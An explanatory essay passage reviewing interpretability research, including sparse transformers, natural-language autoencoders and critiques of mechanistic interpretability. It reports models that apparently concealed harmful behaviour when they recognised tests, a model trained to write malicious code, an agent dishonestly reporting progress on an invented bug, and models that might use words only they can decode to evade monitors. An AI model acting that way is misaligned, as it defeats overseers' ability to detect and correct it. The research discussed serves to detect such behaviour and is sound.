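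These limits matter less for discovering problems. In Anthropic's tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when a model had apparently recognised that it was being tested, and removing those representations could expose harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words are a good reason to investigate a model further, but their absence would be poor evidence that it is safe, since a tacit goal may not correspond to any word in the workspace.

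Researchers can also target the workspace to steer a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, in situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. Its average dishonesty score, where 1 is the most dishonest, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 without the training. Removing the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the training. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those directions, and obtaining it didn't require anyone to know the model's other features.

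### From activations to sentences and beliefs

Gurnee and colleagues describe three other methods, which produce whole sentences instead of lists of words. One inserts an activation vector into a prompt and has the model itself explain it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activation vectors, using examples with known answers. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, turns the vector into text and then tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The text plays the same role as the latents in an SAE, but nobody has to fix a dictionary in advance.

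These methods can describe relations, such as which animal is chasing which. They take more compute than the lens and may also confabulate, producing a plausible description that doesn't match the activity. Rebuilding the vector from the description offers some protection, because a false description should usually make the reconstruction worse. The protection is incomplete because two models trained together might come to use ordinary words in ways that only they can decode.

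Translating a vector into a correct sentence doesn't show that the vector has the structure of a sentence. We can translate the angle of the arms on Watt's governor into "the engine is running too fast", but the angle has no subject or predicate. This may not matter for safety. If the translation of a network's vector reliably distinguishes "the model is deceiving the user" from "the user is deceiving the model", an overseer can act on it without knowing how the network stores the difference.

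In 2025, David Chalmers, whose network turned active sentences into passives, proposed a related aim that he calls propositional interpretability. The goal is to find out what a system believes and wants. It might believe that Paris is in France, for example, or want the user to be satisfied. Philosophers call beliefs and desires like these propositional attitudes because they are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false. Fodor thought that having such an attitude meant having a sentence in the language of thought. Propositional interpretability need not find such sentences, because a belief could instead depend on many parts of a system and how it uses them.

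This approach suits tacit goals better than a list of features does. It could describe the chatbot with three habits as wanting approval, even though no internal state explicitly represents that goal. It could also attribute the belief that dogs have fur to the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained, which stored all its facts in the same weights. But it is hard to decide which attitudes to attribute. The three habits fit both a desire for approval and a desire to avoid arguments, which would lead to different behaviour if a user asked the chatbot to argue. Researchers would need to test such cases or find something in the mechanism that favours one description.

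### Training networks to have readable circuits

If ordinary networks are hard to interpret, researchers could train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Having few connections limits how much a neuron can mix unrelated concepts, and it gives people fewer connections to trace.

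Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested the models on 20 simple tasks, searching for the smallest circuit that could do each one with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which has only nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching kind of quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

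Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold, whereas a programmer would probably count the open brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the network correctly closes both. If the same list goes on for 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the network closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

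This is a particularly good example of understanding without symbols, and it is the sort of evidence that was needed to support Smolensky's view. The depth of the list is a graded quantity, and anyone who described the network as counting brackets would have predicted the wrong answer for long lists.

A third circuit looks more classical. To remember whether a variable called "current" holds a set or some text, the network attaches the variable's name to the place where its value first appears, and later uses the name to retrieve that value. But the variable always had the same name in the version of the task the researchers analysed, so their analysis doesn't show whether the network can do this whatever the variable is called.

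Sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense models. On more complex tasks, sparse models still use neurons with several functions. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one by one, but that the same isn't true of dense models. So the readable parts of a sparse model may result from how researchers trained it.

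Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translated activity between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that sparse models can help explain specific behaviours of dense ones, but the dense model in these experiments had only four layers.

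### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers should largely stop trying to explain networks from their smallest parts. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They also point out that a large model's weights can fill terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job.

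This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining how the model works. For example, a database can contain terabytes of facts and retrieve any of them by one simple rule. The argument doesn't apply to an explanation of a single behaviour, such as closing brackets.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument is the field's record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers looked at a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's change of direction, but they overstate it by writing that the company was giving less priority to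 mechanistic interpretability. Smith and colleagues said this only of fundamental research on SAEs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which involves finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. They note that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that a model's overall organisation matters more than any one part. Self-repair complicates this argument, because a part can matter in normal operation even if others take over its role when it is removed.

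One reader commented on Hendrycks and Hiscott's article that representation engineering makes assumptions too, since it treats concepts as directions that stay the same across contexts. Another described a small language model in which 13 of 15 SAE features had almost no effect on their own, but some groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times larger than the best single feature. This is an informal report of one experiment, but if the result holds up, researchers can reach the patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study by starting with features. The two approaches do seem to overlap. The Jacobian lens, for example, starts from the model's overall tendency to say a word and ends with directions that researchers can trace through individual layers.

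Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that simple explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The bracket circuit is a small counterexample, because understanding the mechanism revealed the unusual case. DeepMind's linear probe, by contrast, recognised harmful requests almost perfectly, even when they used two unseen jailbreaks. But examining the probe doesn't reveal what kind of jailbreak would get past it.
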